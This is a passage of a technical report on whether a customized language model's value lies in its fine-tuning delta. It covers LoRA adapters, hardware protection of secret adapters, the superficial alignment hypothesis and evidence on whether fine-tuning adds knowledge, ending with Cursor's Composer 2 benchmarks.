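# Whether a Customized Language Model's Value Lies Mainly in Its Fine-Tuning Delta

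## Public base models, private adapters and four meanings of value

A customized language model is a general-purpose language model that an organisation has trained further for a narrower job, such as reviewing contracts or writing code inside one company's product. The original model, called the base model, is often one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network turns input into output. Anyone who has them can run the model, copy it or train it further. A company that customizes a public base model can therefore keep only its changes to itself, since its rivals have the base model too.

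How much of the customized model's value lies in that change matters in practice, because guarding weights costs money and limits where a model can run. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) describes open-weight models as "far from the norm" in enterprise AI, though more popular in heavily regulated industries. Some sizeable companies have nonetheless made extensive use of them. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) discusses Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, the networking company Cisco, and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor.

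### How developers train a base model and then change it

A developer first pretrains a model by training it to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, today's leading models have upwards of a trillion weights and are trained on tens of trillions of tokens. A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer requests, so developers often publish a second version with extra training in following instructions. Either version can serve as the base for a customization, but a gain over the pretrained-only version includes the effect of ordinary training that gets the model to answer at all.

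Fine-tuning, in the broad sense, is any further training of a base model for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with example answers and adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of each token in the example answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. For instance, to teach a model to query databases, the developer pairs English questions with the correct SQL commands.

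Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. The model produces its own, a test or a judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares each score with the group's average. Cursor uses a very similar algorithm. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor gives the model coding tasks in an imitation of the Cursor editor, with the same tools, and rewards code that is correct and succinct and follows good engineering practice.

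Continued pretraining resumes next-token prediction on text from one domain, using far more text than SFT normally does. Lorica reports that Thomson Reuters trained on 200 billion tokens of legal, regulatory, news and other material. Companies usually include some general text so that the model keeps its existing abilities. They can also combine these methods. Cursor continued the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights, on a mixture of mostly code, then added a short phase of SFT and finished with large-scale RL.

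### The delta and the adapter

The delta is the customized model's weights minus the base model's weights. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the base weights as Φ₀ and the delta as ΔΦ, so the customized weights are Φ₀ + ΔΦ. If training updates every weight, the delta contains as many numbers as the base, which is 175 billion for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Cursor's RL updates all of the weights, so its delta is as large as the base model, Kimi K2.5. Because the base is public, anyone who obtains the full customized weights can recover the delta by subtraction, so keeping the delta secret requires keeping the customized model secret too.

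Hu and colleagues suspected that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than its size suggests. Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the base frozen and trains a small separate set of weights, an adapter, that stores the delta. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, and for each matrix W that the developer chooses to adapt, LoRA substitutes

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

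Here W turns an input of d_in numbers into an output of d_out numbers. The matrix A reduces the same input to r numbers, and B expands those to d_out numbers. The result is multiplied by the constant α/r and added to W's output. The rank r is small, often between 1 and a few hundred. Training changes only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so the customized model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins.

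The adapter has fewer parameters than the full matrix because of the shapes of A and B. A has r × d_in entries and B has d_out × r, for a total of r(d_in + d_out), compared with d_in × d_out for the full matrix (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter needs 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 parameters, while the full matrix has 16,777,216, or 128 times as many.

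For a whole model, the ratio depends on the rank and on how many matrices the developer adapts. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 at rank 4, which cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. At those sizes, the base model and a hundred adapters would take about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would take 35 terabytes. Thinking Machines got better results by adapting every weight matrix, which at rank 256 took 0.70 billion parameters for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of about eight billion. Its LoRA runs learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples, but fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity.

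### Public base, secret adapter

An adapter is a separate file, so its owner can keep it secret even when the base model is public. The easiest way is to keep the adapter on the company's own servers and sell only the model's answers. A company can do the same with a full set of customized weights. For example, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor offers Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2, through its editor and has not disclosed the additional training data.

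An adapter is harder to protect when the model has to run on someone else's machine. Encryption protects a stored file, but the adapter must be decrypted for use, and whoever controls an ordinary computer can read its memory. Designers address this with a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor that the hardware isolates even from the machine's operator. Remote attestation lets a distant party verify which software is running inside that region.

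Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a service of this kind for three parties: a cloud operator with the hardware, an owner with an adapter, and a client with confidential inputs. The base model is public, and the adapter is stored encrypted. When the service starts, the adapter's owner checks the attestation and confirms that the encrypted connection ends inside the isolated region before sending the decryption key. The client makes the same checks before sending any input. The base and adapter then run together inside the region, and the protection adds about 1% to the running time. The design does not try to stop a client from training an imitation on answers legitimately received from the service.

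An earlier system put only the private part in the isolated region and left the public part on an ordinary graphics processor, which is much faster. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains why the model should be split before it is trained. Previous designs trained a whole model on private data and then hid selected layers, so an attacker who had the public pretrained model could fill in most of what was missing. Attempts to steal the model reached 3.85 to 4.56 times the accuracy possible from its outputs alone, compared with 4.57 times when the model was wholly unprotected. TEESlice splits the model first and uses the private data to train only the hidden slices, so the exposed part keeps its public weights and contains nothing private. Training a LoRA adapter on a frozen base likewise keeps private data out of the base weights.

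Some owners want to protect the base too. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) moves the most important components of the base model's weights into the protected adapter, so that the base produces nonsense without it. Unlike a public base, the base in this case is itself a trade secret. Some customizers also publish part of their work. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson Technical Report*, for example, accompanies a smaller version of the company's model with open weights.

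Where the base model is public, the case for these protections depends on the adapter being worth stealing. Li, Ma and Yan write in their introduction that it is, because it "embodies task data, training investment, and proprietary capability". They take this as a premise, which is reasonable for a paper about hardware security. This report examines that premise, which combines several properties that an adapter could have or lack independently.

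### Four things "value" can mean

Marginal gain is what the customized model scores or earns minus what the base model would score or earn alone. An excellent customized model can have a small marginal gain if the base model was nearly as good.

Replacement cost is what an outsider without the delta would have to spend to get an equally good one, and it depends heavily on what the outsider already has. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) puts the final training run at $450,000 and the two-year effort at about $40 million for staff and computing combined. A rival with the company's data and a finished recipe would spend roughly $450,000. Without either, a rival might fail even with $40 million, because much of the training material belongs to the company.

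A third sense of value is the amount of information in the delta, measured in bits. File size is a poor guide to it. A LoRA adapter takes up as much space before training as after, although before training its B matrix is all zeros and the adapter holds nothing about the task. Thinking Machines estimated the information in one of its RL runs, which used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If every attempt yields one bit, the run supplied 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, while even the smallest LoRA adapter for that model had three million parameters. A delta that holds little information can still be valuable, just as a short bank password can.

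Value can also mean the harm that would follow if the delta revealed its training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues study both model stealing, used to get a working copy of the model, and membership inference, used to determine whether a particular record was among the training examples, and treat them separately. With medical or legal files, the harm would fall partly on patients and clients who have no stake in the product, so an owner could have good reason to restrict access to an adapter that no competitor would pay for.

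The adapter that Li, Ma and Yan used to test their own service shows how much these meanings of value can differ. It customizes Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, to read a conversation about booking a hotel or restaurant and list what the customer currently wants. With the adapter, the model got the entire list right in 62.00% of 400 dialogues. Without it, but with three similar worked examples in the prompt, the base model did so in 14.25%. Li, Ma and Yan did not test the base model without examples on these dialogues, so the large difference of 47.75 points is not quite the marginal gain as defined above. It is arguably more useful, because it compares the adapter with an alternative that requires no training. On this measure, Li, Ma and Yan are right to conclude that the adapter has substantial value for the task.

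Yet they trained it on 3,000 dialogues from MultiWOZ 2.2, a public dataset, and their paper gives the rank, the learning rate and the other main settings. The replacement cost is therefore low, since anyone who wanted an equally good adapter could probably train one without stealing theirs. A leak of the training data would do almost no harm, because the dialogues are already public. The encrypted adapter takes up 51.40 mebibytes and the base model's files 392.71, but these sizes are a poor measure of the information in each. The base is stored at only four bits per weight, and file size is in any case a poor guide to how much the adapter learned. These points don't undermine the experiment, which used public data as a stand-in for a private owner's. But a big improvement on a test is not enough to make an adapter worth hiding. A hospital's adapter, by contrast, could be worth hiding even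 if it barely improved accuracy, because patients' details might be recoverable from its weights.

The same test shows how hard it is to say what an adapter has added. Because 98.75% of the base model's answers had a valid structure, bad formatting does not explain its low score, and Li, Ma and Yan infer that the adapter mainly improved the extraction of information. But the scoring also followed particular conventions, such as leaving out a suggestion by the assistant that the customer had not accepted. A model might understand the conversation and still fail because it did not know these conventions. A central question in the dispute is whether learning them counts as a new skill or as a house style.

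### Three positions

One position is that a model gets almost all of its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it a format and style for presenting them. If so, most deltas would be easy to replace.

Others, however, hold that fine-tuning adds knowledge and skill, as Cursor reports of its own model, and that a good delta can therefore contain a capability that its base lacked.

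The remaining view is that the lasting value lies in the base model, the data and the training process, and that any one delta is a product its maker will soon replace. Similarly, Thomson Reuters (2026) says it has changed the model underneath its own "many times" and will keep doing so.

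## The case that fine-tuning mostly teaches format and style

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) contains the standard statement of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It proposes that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, meaning the SFT and RL that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

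A pretrained model has learned the formats of its training text, such as forum arguments, exam papers and encyclopedia entries, so it may respond to a question with several more questions. If the hypothesis is right, the model already has what it needs for a good answer, and fine-tuning mainly gets it to respond as an assistant would. Zhou and colleagues inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning, which they could test.

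*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this idea a dominant perspective on what supervised fine-tuning does. But the idea is loosely worded. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that its terms "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no precise definition, and proposes instead to measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score.

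### A thousand examples

To test the corollary, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's pretrained LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens in total, without RL. They called the resulting model LIMA. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

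They then collected 300 new prompts, 230 written by a second group of authors and 70 from Reddit. For each prompt, crowd workers saw one answer from LIMA and one from another model. They could prefer either answer or judge that neither was significantly better.

The best-known result is that LIMA's answers were equivalent or preferable to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, a figure that includes ties. According to the critical blog post *MetaAI*, the workers preferred LIMA's answer 18% of the time and GPT-4's 57% of the time, and saw no significant difference in the other 25%. GPT-4 won about three times as often as it lost. That was still a respectable result for a model with 1,000 training examples, but much less impressive than the 43% figure suggests.

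GPT-4 differed from LIMA in its base model as well as its fine-tuning, so comparing LIMA with Alpaca 65B tests the hypothesis better. Zhou and colleagues trained Alpaca 65B from the same LLaMA base on 52,000 examples. The crowd workers preferred LIMA 53% of the time and Alpaca 26%. In other experiments, with a smaller LLaMA, using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the helpfulness scores that ChatGPT gave, but using more varied prompts and better answers did.

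LIMA could also hold a conversation, although none of its original training examples had more than one turn. After Zhou and colleagues added just 30 dialogues to the training set, the share of its replies that they rated excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1% in a test of only ten conversations. They took this as a sign that the model already had the ability to converse, since 30 dialogues seem far too few to create it.

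Much of this evidence depends on which answers people preferred. *MetaAI* objects that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks, so readers could not tell whether LIMA could pass a law exam or write code that met a specification. One commenter replied that human judgements are probably better than most benchmarks, because benchmark questions leak into training data and many are badly designed. Both points seem right, since a preference test may be a good measure of how pleasant an assistant is to use while being a poor measure of what it knows.

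Judges can also reward features that have little to do with knowledge. *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a crude alternative to LIMA's careful selection, which is to keep the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from Alpaca's 52,000. With GPT-4 as the judge, a Llama-2-7B model trained on these beat one trained on LIMA's examples in 46.3% of comparisons and lost in 28.3%. Long answers may contain more useful detail, so the judge was not necessarily wrong. But if length alone can produce such a lead, preference tests are likely to exaggerate how much of a model's quality comes from style.

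LIMA showed that a little fine-tuning greatly improves general conversation, but it did not show that extensive fine-tuning on specialised material adds nothing, which is what a company with its own data would want to know. Raghavendra and colleagues later supported this objection with tasks on which performance keeps improving as the training set grows.

### Comparing two models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing models before and after tuning. They recorded the tuned model's answer to a question, always taking the most probable token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, then noted how highly the base model ranked the tuned model's next token by probability. They call a position unshifted if this rank, η, is 1, marginal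 if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is greater than 3.

For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions over 1,000 questions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal, and 7.8% were shifted. The shifted share was similarly low for two other pairs of models. Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank" at the start of a polite opening, "However", "Here" before a list, and "sorry" or "cannot" in a refusal. In an answer about dogs, by contrast, the word "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were at unshifted positions. Differences were largest near the beginning of an answer and shrank as it went on.

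Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about adapters in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*. In their experiments, LoRA learned only how to begin a response and which style tokens to use, and training all the weights made the model's knowledge worse. They studied instruction tuning for general conversation, so the result may not hold for every adapter. If it did, there would be little point in hiding one.

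The token comparison favors the base model, which always receives the tuned model's answer so far. Once an answer begins "Thank you for asking! The", most of the difficulty of getting a base model to answer is over. Lin and colleagues regard this as support for their view, since it shows that a suitable beginning can bring out the base model's knowledge. But the comparison doesn't show that the base model would have written 77.7% of the answer by itself.

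A model's ability can change substantially even when few of its tokens do. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared base models with versions trained by RL on mathematics. The two models' predictions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with another. The team then had the base model write solutions, substituting the RL model's choice at a small fraction of positions. Accuracy rose to the RL model's level as they made more substitutions. When they put a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the RL model's solutions, accuracy fell back to the base level.

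A few tokens can evidently determine whether a long solution succeeds, for example by settling which method to try. A small number of changed tokens therefore doesn't show that little was gained. The result is still compatible with a weaker form of the hypothesis, because the RL models mostly produced tokens to which the base model already assigned high probability.

Lin and colleagues' low percentages may also be specific to chat. The Alibaba team found that SFT on reasoning changed far more of Qwen2.5-32B's predictions than RL did. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports the same contrast for Qwen3-14B, and adds that SFT shifted many tokens irrelevant to the task. So SFT can change a model's output broadly, even if part of that change only imitates how the example answers were written.

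### Whether a prompt can replace the tuning

If tuning mostly selects a style, a prompt might do the same. Lin and colleagues built one called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three sample questions with answers, 1,011 tokens in total. Each answer responds to the question in a friendly way, covers the main points in detail and ends with a short summary. The method uses the same prompt for every question and leaves the base model's weights unchanged.

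GPT models graded the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the URIAL prompt, while its officially tuned version averaged 4.44. Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 with the prompt and 4.67 after tuning, but the weaker Llama-2-7B scored higher after tuning (4.47) than with the prompt (4.33).

The style of the three answers mattered a great deal. With plainly written examples, Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18. Its answers were also much shorter, averaging 87 words compared with 200 under URIAL, so the same doubt about what judges reward applies here. Lin and colleagues caution that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents that act in several steps. Cursor and Thomson Reuters sell products closer to those tasks than to friendly answers to general questions.

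*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on more models with MT-Bench, a test in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 grades both answers out of ten. Models usually scored lower with the URIAL prompt than after tuning. Llama-2-70B, one of the models in the original study, had nearly equal scores, 7.11 with URIAL and 7.20 after tuning. The scores were 6.13 and 8.00 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 6.50 and 8.99 for GPT-4.

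Much of the shortfall came from follow-up questions. With URIAL, GPT-4's base model scored 7.96 on the first question but 5.04 on the second, where the tuned GPT-4 scored 9.03. URIAL's examples all stop after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-ups rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The better prompt helped, but the model still scored well below the tuned version's 7.73.

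The same paper also reports a result that is surprisingly favourable to the hypothesis. When the software always picked the most probable token, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions with no examples in its prompt, against 7.00 with URIAL. Some of the prompt's apparent effect therefore came from how the software picked tokens. The base model's answers got worse under more random settings, while the tuned model's stayed good, so tuning had at least made the behaviour more reliable.

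Zhao and colleagues also gave both methods the same examples. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, prompting and SFT did about equally well on first questions with up to 50 examples. Prompting stopped improving after about 30 examples, but SFT kept improving beyond 50 and nearly matched the official tuned model with 4,000, a number most companies could easily obtain. These results support the claim that a small training set suffices for chat better than the claim that no training is needed.

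### How much of the gain in mathematics is format

Mathematics is a harder test for the hypothesis because tone doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already had a strong mathematical foundation from pretraining, on only ten worked solutions for each benchmark. They then damaged the solutions in various ways and trained the model again. They averaged the scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

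| The ten training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.8 |
| Correct step-by-step solutions | 64.0 |
| Step-by-step solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 |
| Solutions with the steps in disorder | 52.4 |
| Solutions containing garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Reasoning that does not match the answer | 46.7 |
| Final answers without any working | 8.3 |

The solutions with wrong answers produced 94% of the improvement, even though ten examples can hardly teach much mathematics and wrong answers can teach even less. The best published result that Yang and colleagues cite for this base model, from a much more elaborate method, was 66.7. Adding data did not steadily improve performance either. On four of the benchmarks, the model did no better with 2,500 examples from each source than with ten. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from format.

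This definition of format is broad, however. It covers the whole step-by-step procedure, and working through a problem in steps is part of solving it. A solution with a wrong answer may also contain many sound steps. When the reasoning in the examples did not match the answer, the model kept only about a third of the improvement, so the content of the examples had some effect. A more accurate conclusion would be that the model could already do much of the mathematics and needed to learn to write out its working.

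The result also depends heavily on the base model. Across six benchmarks, ten examples raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 34.5 to 57.3, close to the 61.0 of its official tuned version. The same examples raised Llama-3.1-8B from 3.6 to 11.2, far below its tuned version's 38.9, and DeepSeek-Math-7B from 9.9 to 10.2, far below its tuned version's 37.8. Yang and colleagues suggest that weaker models cannot pick up the format from so few examples. That may be so, but the official tuning of these models could also have added mathematical skill, which this experiment cannot rule out.

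Two papers also point to limits of SFT. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), SFT quickly added 5.5 points on a benchmark that is sensitive to answer format, but only 3.3 on the main target, where GRPO added 9.8. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) tests whether models recognise when Pythagoras' theorem applies, using questions that mention a "right angle" even though the triangle has none. It argues that ordinary SFT mostly teaches models which words tend to occur together, and often worsens errors such as misapplying the theorem.

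Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, found evidence against the view that all SFT mostly teaches format and style. They let a base model write solutions and compared its next token with that of a version trained to reason at length. Where the tokens differed, the researchers identified the type of reasoning step the trained model was taking, such as checking a result, and adjusted the base model's internal activations to encourage that type of step. This recovered about 76% of the improvement over the base model for models trained by RL, but only 11% for models trained by SFT on a stronger model's solutions.

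Venhoff and colleagues infer that SFT of this sort installs new ways of reasoning. This is plausible but not certain, because the base model might have had the ability in a form that their adjustments could not reach. It is consistent with one of Yang and colleagues' results, though. When they took the ten solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong model with a long-winded style of reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell from 34.5 to 31.2. Ten examples seem to be enough to bring out a way of working that a model already has but too few to teach it an unfamiliar one.

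### Two tokens in place of training

Striking recent evidence for the hypothesis comes from an experiment that involved no training. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let it write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model, the tokens were a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". This raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version of the model trained by RL. Starting Qwen3-14B's answers with "Alright" and a comma raised its accuracy from 72% to 87%, but did not improve its coding.

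Wang and colleagues traced the effect to the base model's training. Late in pretraining, Olmo's developers had included reasoning traces written by other models, and 83% of these traces began with "Okay". To check that this was the cause, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and repeated the training. When answers began with "Chicken", the model trained on the edited data reached 37.2% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for the model trained on the unedited data.

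This supports the claim that the ability was in the base model before RL, but it also shows how the meaning of "base model" has changed. In 2023 a base model had learned mostly from ordinary text. Olmo's developers included worked reasoning in pretraining, so the base model already had part of what fine-tuning might once have added. A company that customizes such a model has less to gain from teaching it to reason step by step, and an outsider with the same public weights starts with the same ability.

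### What this implies for secrecy

A delta that only selects a format can have a large marginal gain and still be easy to replace. Fine-tuning on ten solutions from a publicly available model raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 26 points, so even if a company kept the resulting adapter secret, a competitor could reproduce it in an afternoon. Sometimes the competitor could use opening tokens instead of an adapter. Wang and colleagues found theirs with 30 practice problems and no answer key, by choosing the opening after which the model's repeated attempts agreed most often.

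Format is also hard to hide, because every answer a customer receives shows it. Encrypting the adapter doesn't stop a competitor from collecting enough answers to use as training examples. The same is true of many house conventions, such as the rule in Li, Ma and Yan's booking test that a suggestion counts only once the customer has accepted it.

Zhou and colleagues say that writing LIMA's examples took significant effort and would be difficult to scale up, so a format that experts have refined over months would take an imitator more work than one would guess from LIMA's numbers. Most of that work would still be in writing the examples, and a rival who could read the product's answers would avoid much of it. If the hypothesis is right about a company's delta, the main reason to keep that delta secret would be to protect any confidential information it had absorbed from the examples.

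## The case that fine-tuning adds knowledge and skill

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own data usually wants it to get more bug fixes, contracts or customer queries right, and cares less about giving it a pleasant manner. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) were the first to challenge the superficial alignment hypothesis systematically, by testing it on tasks of that kind. They took the hypothesis to imply, among other things, that a model needs only a few examples to reach its best possible score on a task. They conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

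### Scores that rise with more examples

Raghavendra and colleagues started from pretrained-only versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They avoided the official instruction-tuned versions because those had probably already received a lot of training on similar tasks.

| Task | Training examples available | Test |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 7,500 from GSM8K | GSM8K test questions |
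| Questions that need two facts in sequence | 2,700 from SubQA | 100 held-out SubQA questions |
| Writing code | 10,000 from StarCoder Self-Align | HumanEval+ |
| Following instructions | 5,000 from Conifer or 15,000 from Dolly | IFEval |

For each task they trained the smaller models on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, stopping when the dataset ran out. They used SFT and updated all the weights. The scores closely followed a power law:

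P = aD^(1/b)

Here P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3 8B on mathematics, a was 19.47 and b was 7.66, so ten times as many examples multiplied the score by 10^(1/7.66), or about 1.35. The fitted curve gives about 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500. Each further point takes more examples than the last, but there is no sign of the early plateau the hypothesis predicts.

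Improvement was much slower on some tasks. For the same model on coding, b was 23.43, so ten times as many examples multiplied the score by only 1.10. The law cannot hold indefinitely, since the mathematics curve would pass 100% at around 280,000 examples.

GSM8K's test questions may have leaked into pretraining, so Raghavendra and colleagues also tested their mathematics models on GSM1k, a separate private benchmark, and found a similar trend. The quality of the examples also mattered. The models learned more from Conifer's prompts, which contain many explicit constraints, as IFEval's do, than from the same number of Dolly's simpler ones.

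The base model still made a large difference. Models that were better at a task before fine-tuning remained better after being fine-tuned on the same number of examples. According to the fitted curves, Llama-3 70B would score about 53% on mathematics after 100 examples, while the 8B version would need about 2,500 to reach the same score. A company could get some of the benefit of a large private dataset by choosing a bigger public model.

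### Which errors disappear first

A score could still rise because of better formatting, for instance if the model had often failed to mark its final answer before training. To check this, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers that Llama-3 8B and 70B gave before training and after training on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. They used GPT-4o to check every wrong answer for formatting and reasoning errors, and the mathematics answers for arithmetic errors as well. One answer could contain several kinds of error.

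The format was fairly demanding, since the model had to break a problem into smaller questions, answer each in turn and then give the final answer. Even so, 100 examples were enough to achieve most of the reduction in formatting errors, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew.

Raghavendra and colleagues also report that, for Llama-3 8B, the total number of mistakes correlated more closely with reasoning errors than with formatting errors (r² of 0.98 versus 0.93 for mathematics, and 0.99 versus 0.83 for the two-fact questions). This is weaker evidence than the different timing of the two declines, because it rests on only four versions of the model and because a wrong answer to a mathematics problem usually contains faulty reasoning anyway.

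Raghavendra and colleagues leave open whether the models learned to reason or became more reliable at using reasoning they already had. An information-theoretic objection is that even a large rise in score may require very little new information. But if a company needs thousands of good examples to reach its score, a rival cannot match it with ten.

### General examples and task examples

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies each on 1,000 examples of a particular task. On GSM8K, the LIMA-trained model got 14.7% of the problems right and the task-trained model 46.5%. On the two-fact questions, the scores were 21% and 36%.

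GPT-4o then judged pairs of answers, using the prompt from the LIMA paper. On mathematics, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer 84.4% of the time and the task-trained model's 0.24% of the time, even though the LIMA-trained model got about six in seven problems wrong. But on the two-fact questions, it preferred the more accurate model 57% of the time and the less accurate one 20% of the time. The mathematics result supports the criticism that LIMA's evaluation measured how pleasant an assistant was rather than how much it could do.

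The 32-point difference on GSM8K overstates how much skill the task examples added. Those examples also showed the model how to split a problem into smaller questions, which LIMA's examples mostly did not. Yang and colleagues found that ten worked solutions can be enough to bring out such a procedure in a model with a strong mathematical base. The continued improvement after the first 100 examples is better evidence of added skill, because the model had learned the procedure by then.

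### Facts from after the training cutoff

Knowledge is easier to test than skill, because a model cannot learn in pretraining about events that happen later. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote Facts100, a set of 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's training data ended. Each event has a direct question and a two-step question. For example, the direct question might ask which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the two-step question might ask who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus).

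They compared the pretrained model with a copy first trained to answer two-step questions, using only older facts. They then supplied the news either by fine-tuning on it or by placing the relevant event in the prompt, as a perfect retrieval system would. The table gives the percentage of two-step questions each model got right.

| Model | No news supplied | Fine-tuned on the news | News in the prompt |
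|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| First trained on two-step questions | 27 | 55 | 71 |

The direct questions are a poor test of the fine-tuned models, which were trained on those questions. But fine-tuning on the news still doubled the second model's score on the two-step questions, which were not in the training data. A delta can therefore contain usable facts that its base model lacked.

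Some of the improvement came before the model had seen any of the news. Training on two-step questions raised the score from 12% to 27%, so the model must have been guessing better or making better use of what it knew. The format of the news also mattered. When Raghavendra and colleagues trained the second model on the plain text of the events, as in continued pretraining, it scored only 39%. Putting the news in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning for that model. That makes a delta consisting mainly of facts harder to protect, because a competitor with the same documents could put them in the prompt instead.

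### What Cursor added to Kimi K2.5

Raghavendra and colleagues studied SFT with fairly small training sets and models that are weak by current standards. Cursor's Composer 2 is a test at a much larger scale. Cursor launched it on 19 March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026). The next day, Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory behind Kimi K2.5, confirmed in a statement that Composer 2 was built on that open model (reproduced in Willison, 2026). *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX has since bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build.

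Cursor designed its continued pretraining to deepen the model's knowledge of code and its RL to improve reasoning and the execution of long tasks. To test whether the continued pretraining helped the RL, it gave a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by the same SFT and RL. The better a version had become at predicting code, the more reward it earned during RL, so the extra knowledge seems to have made the later training more productive.

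Because the base model, Kimi K2.5, is public, Cursor could test it alongside the fine-tuned model. Cursor ran Kimi K2.5 in its own harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. Moonshot also reported scores for Kimi K2.5 on two public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, self-reported | Composer 2 | Gain in points |
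|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 | 25.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 10.9 to 14.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 0.7 to 8.6 |

Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual consists of problems that users reported in open-source software. Most of the apparent gain on SWE-bench Multilingual disappears if one uses Moonshot's figure for the base model. Unlike Kimi K2.5, Composer 2 was trained in Cursor's harness, so part of what the delta added was familiarity with Cursor's tools. That is useful to Cursor's customers but isn't a general improvement in programming.

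### Why the gain is largest on Cursor's own benchmark

Cursor built CursorBench from its engineers' own coding sessions, and the tasks differ from those in public benchmarks. The median request is 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on the public tests that Cursor examined. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten on two versions of SWE-bench. In one task, the model receives a short complaint that a program reports failure even after a retry has succeeded, along with some code and the system's logs. The fault is in a tool that translates the code before it runs.

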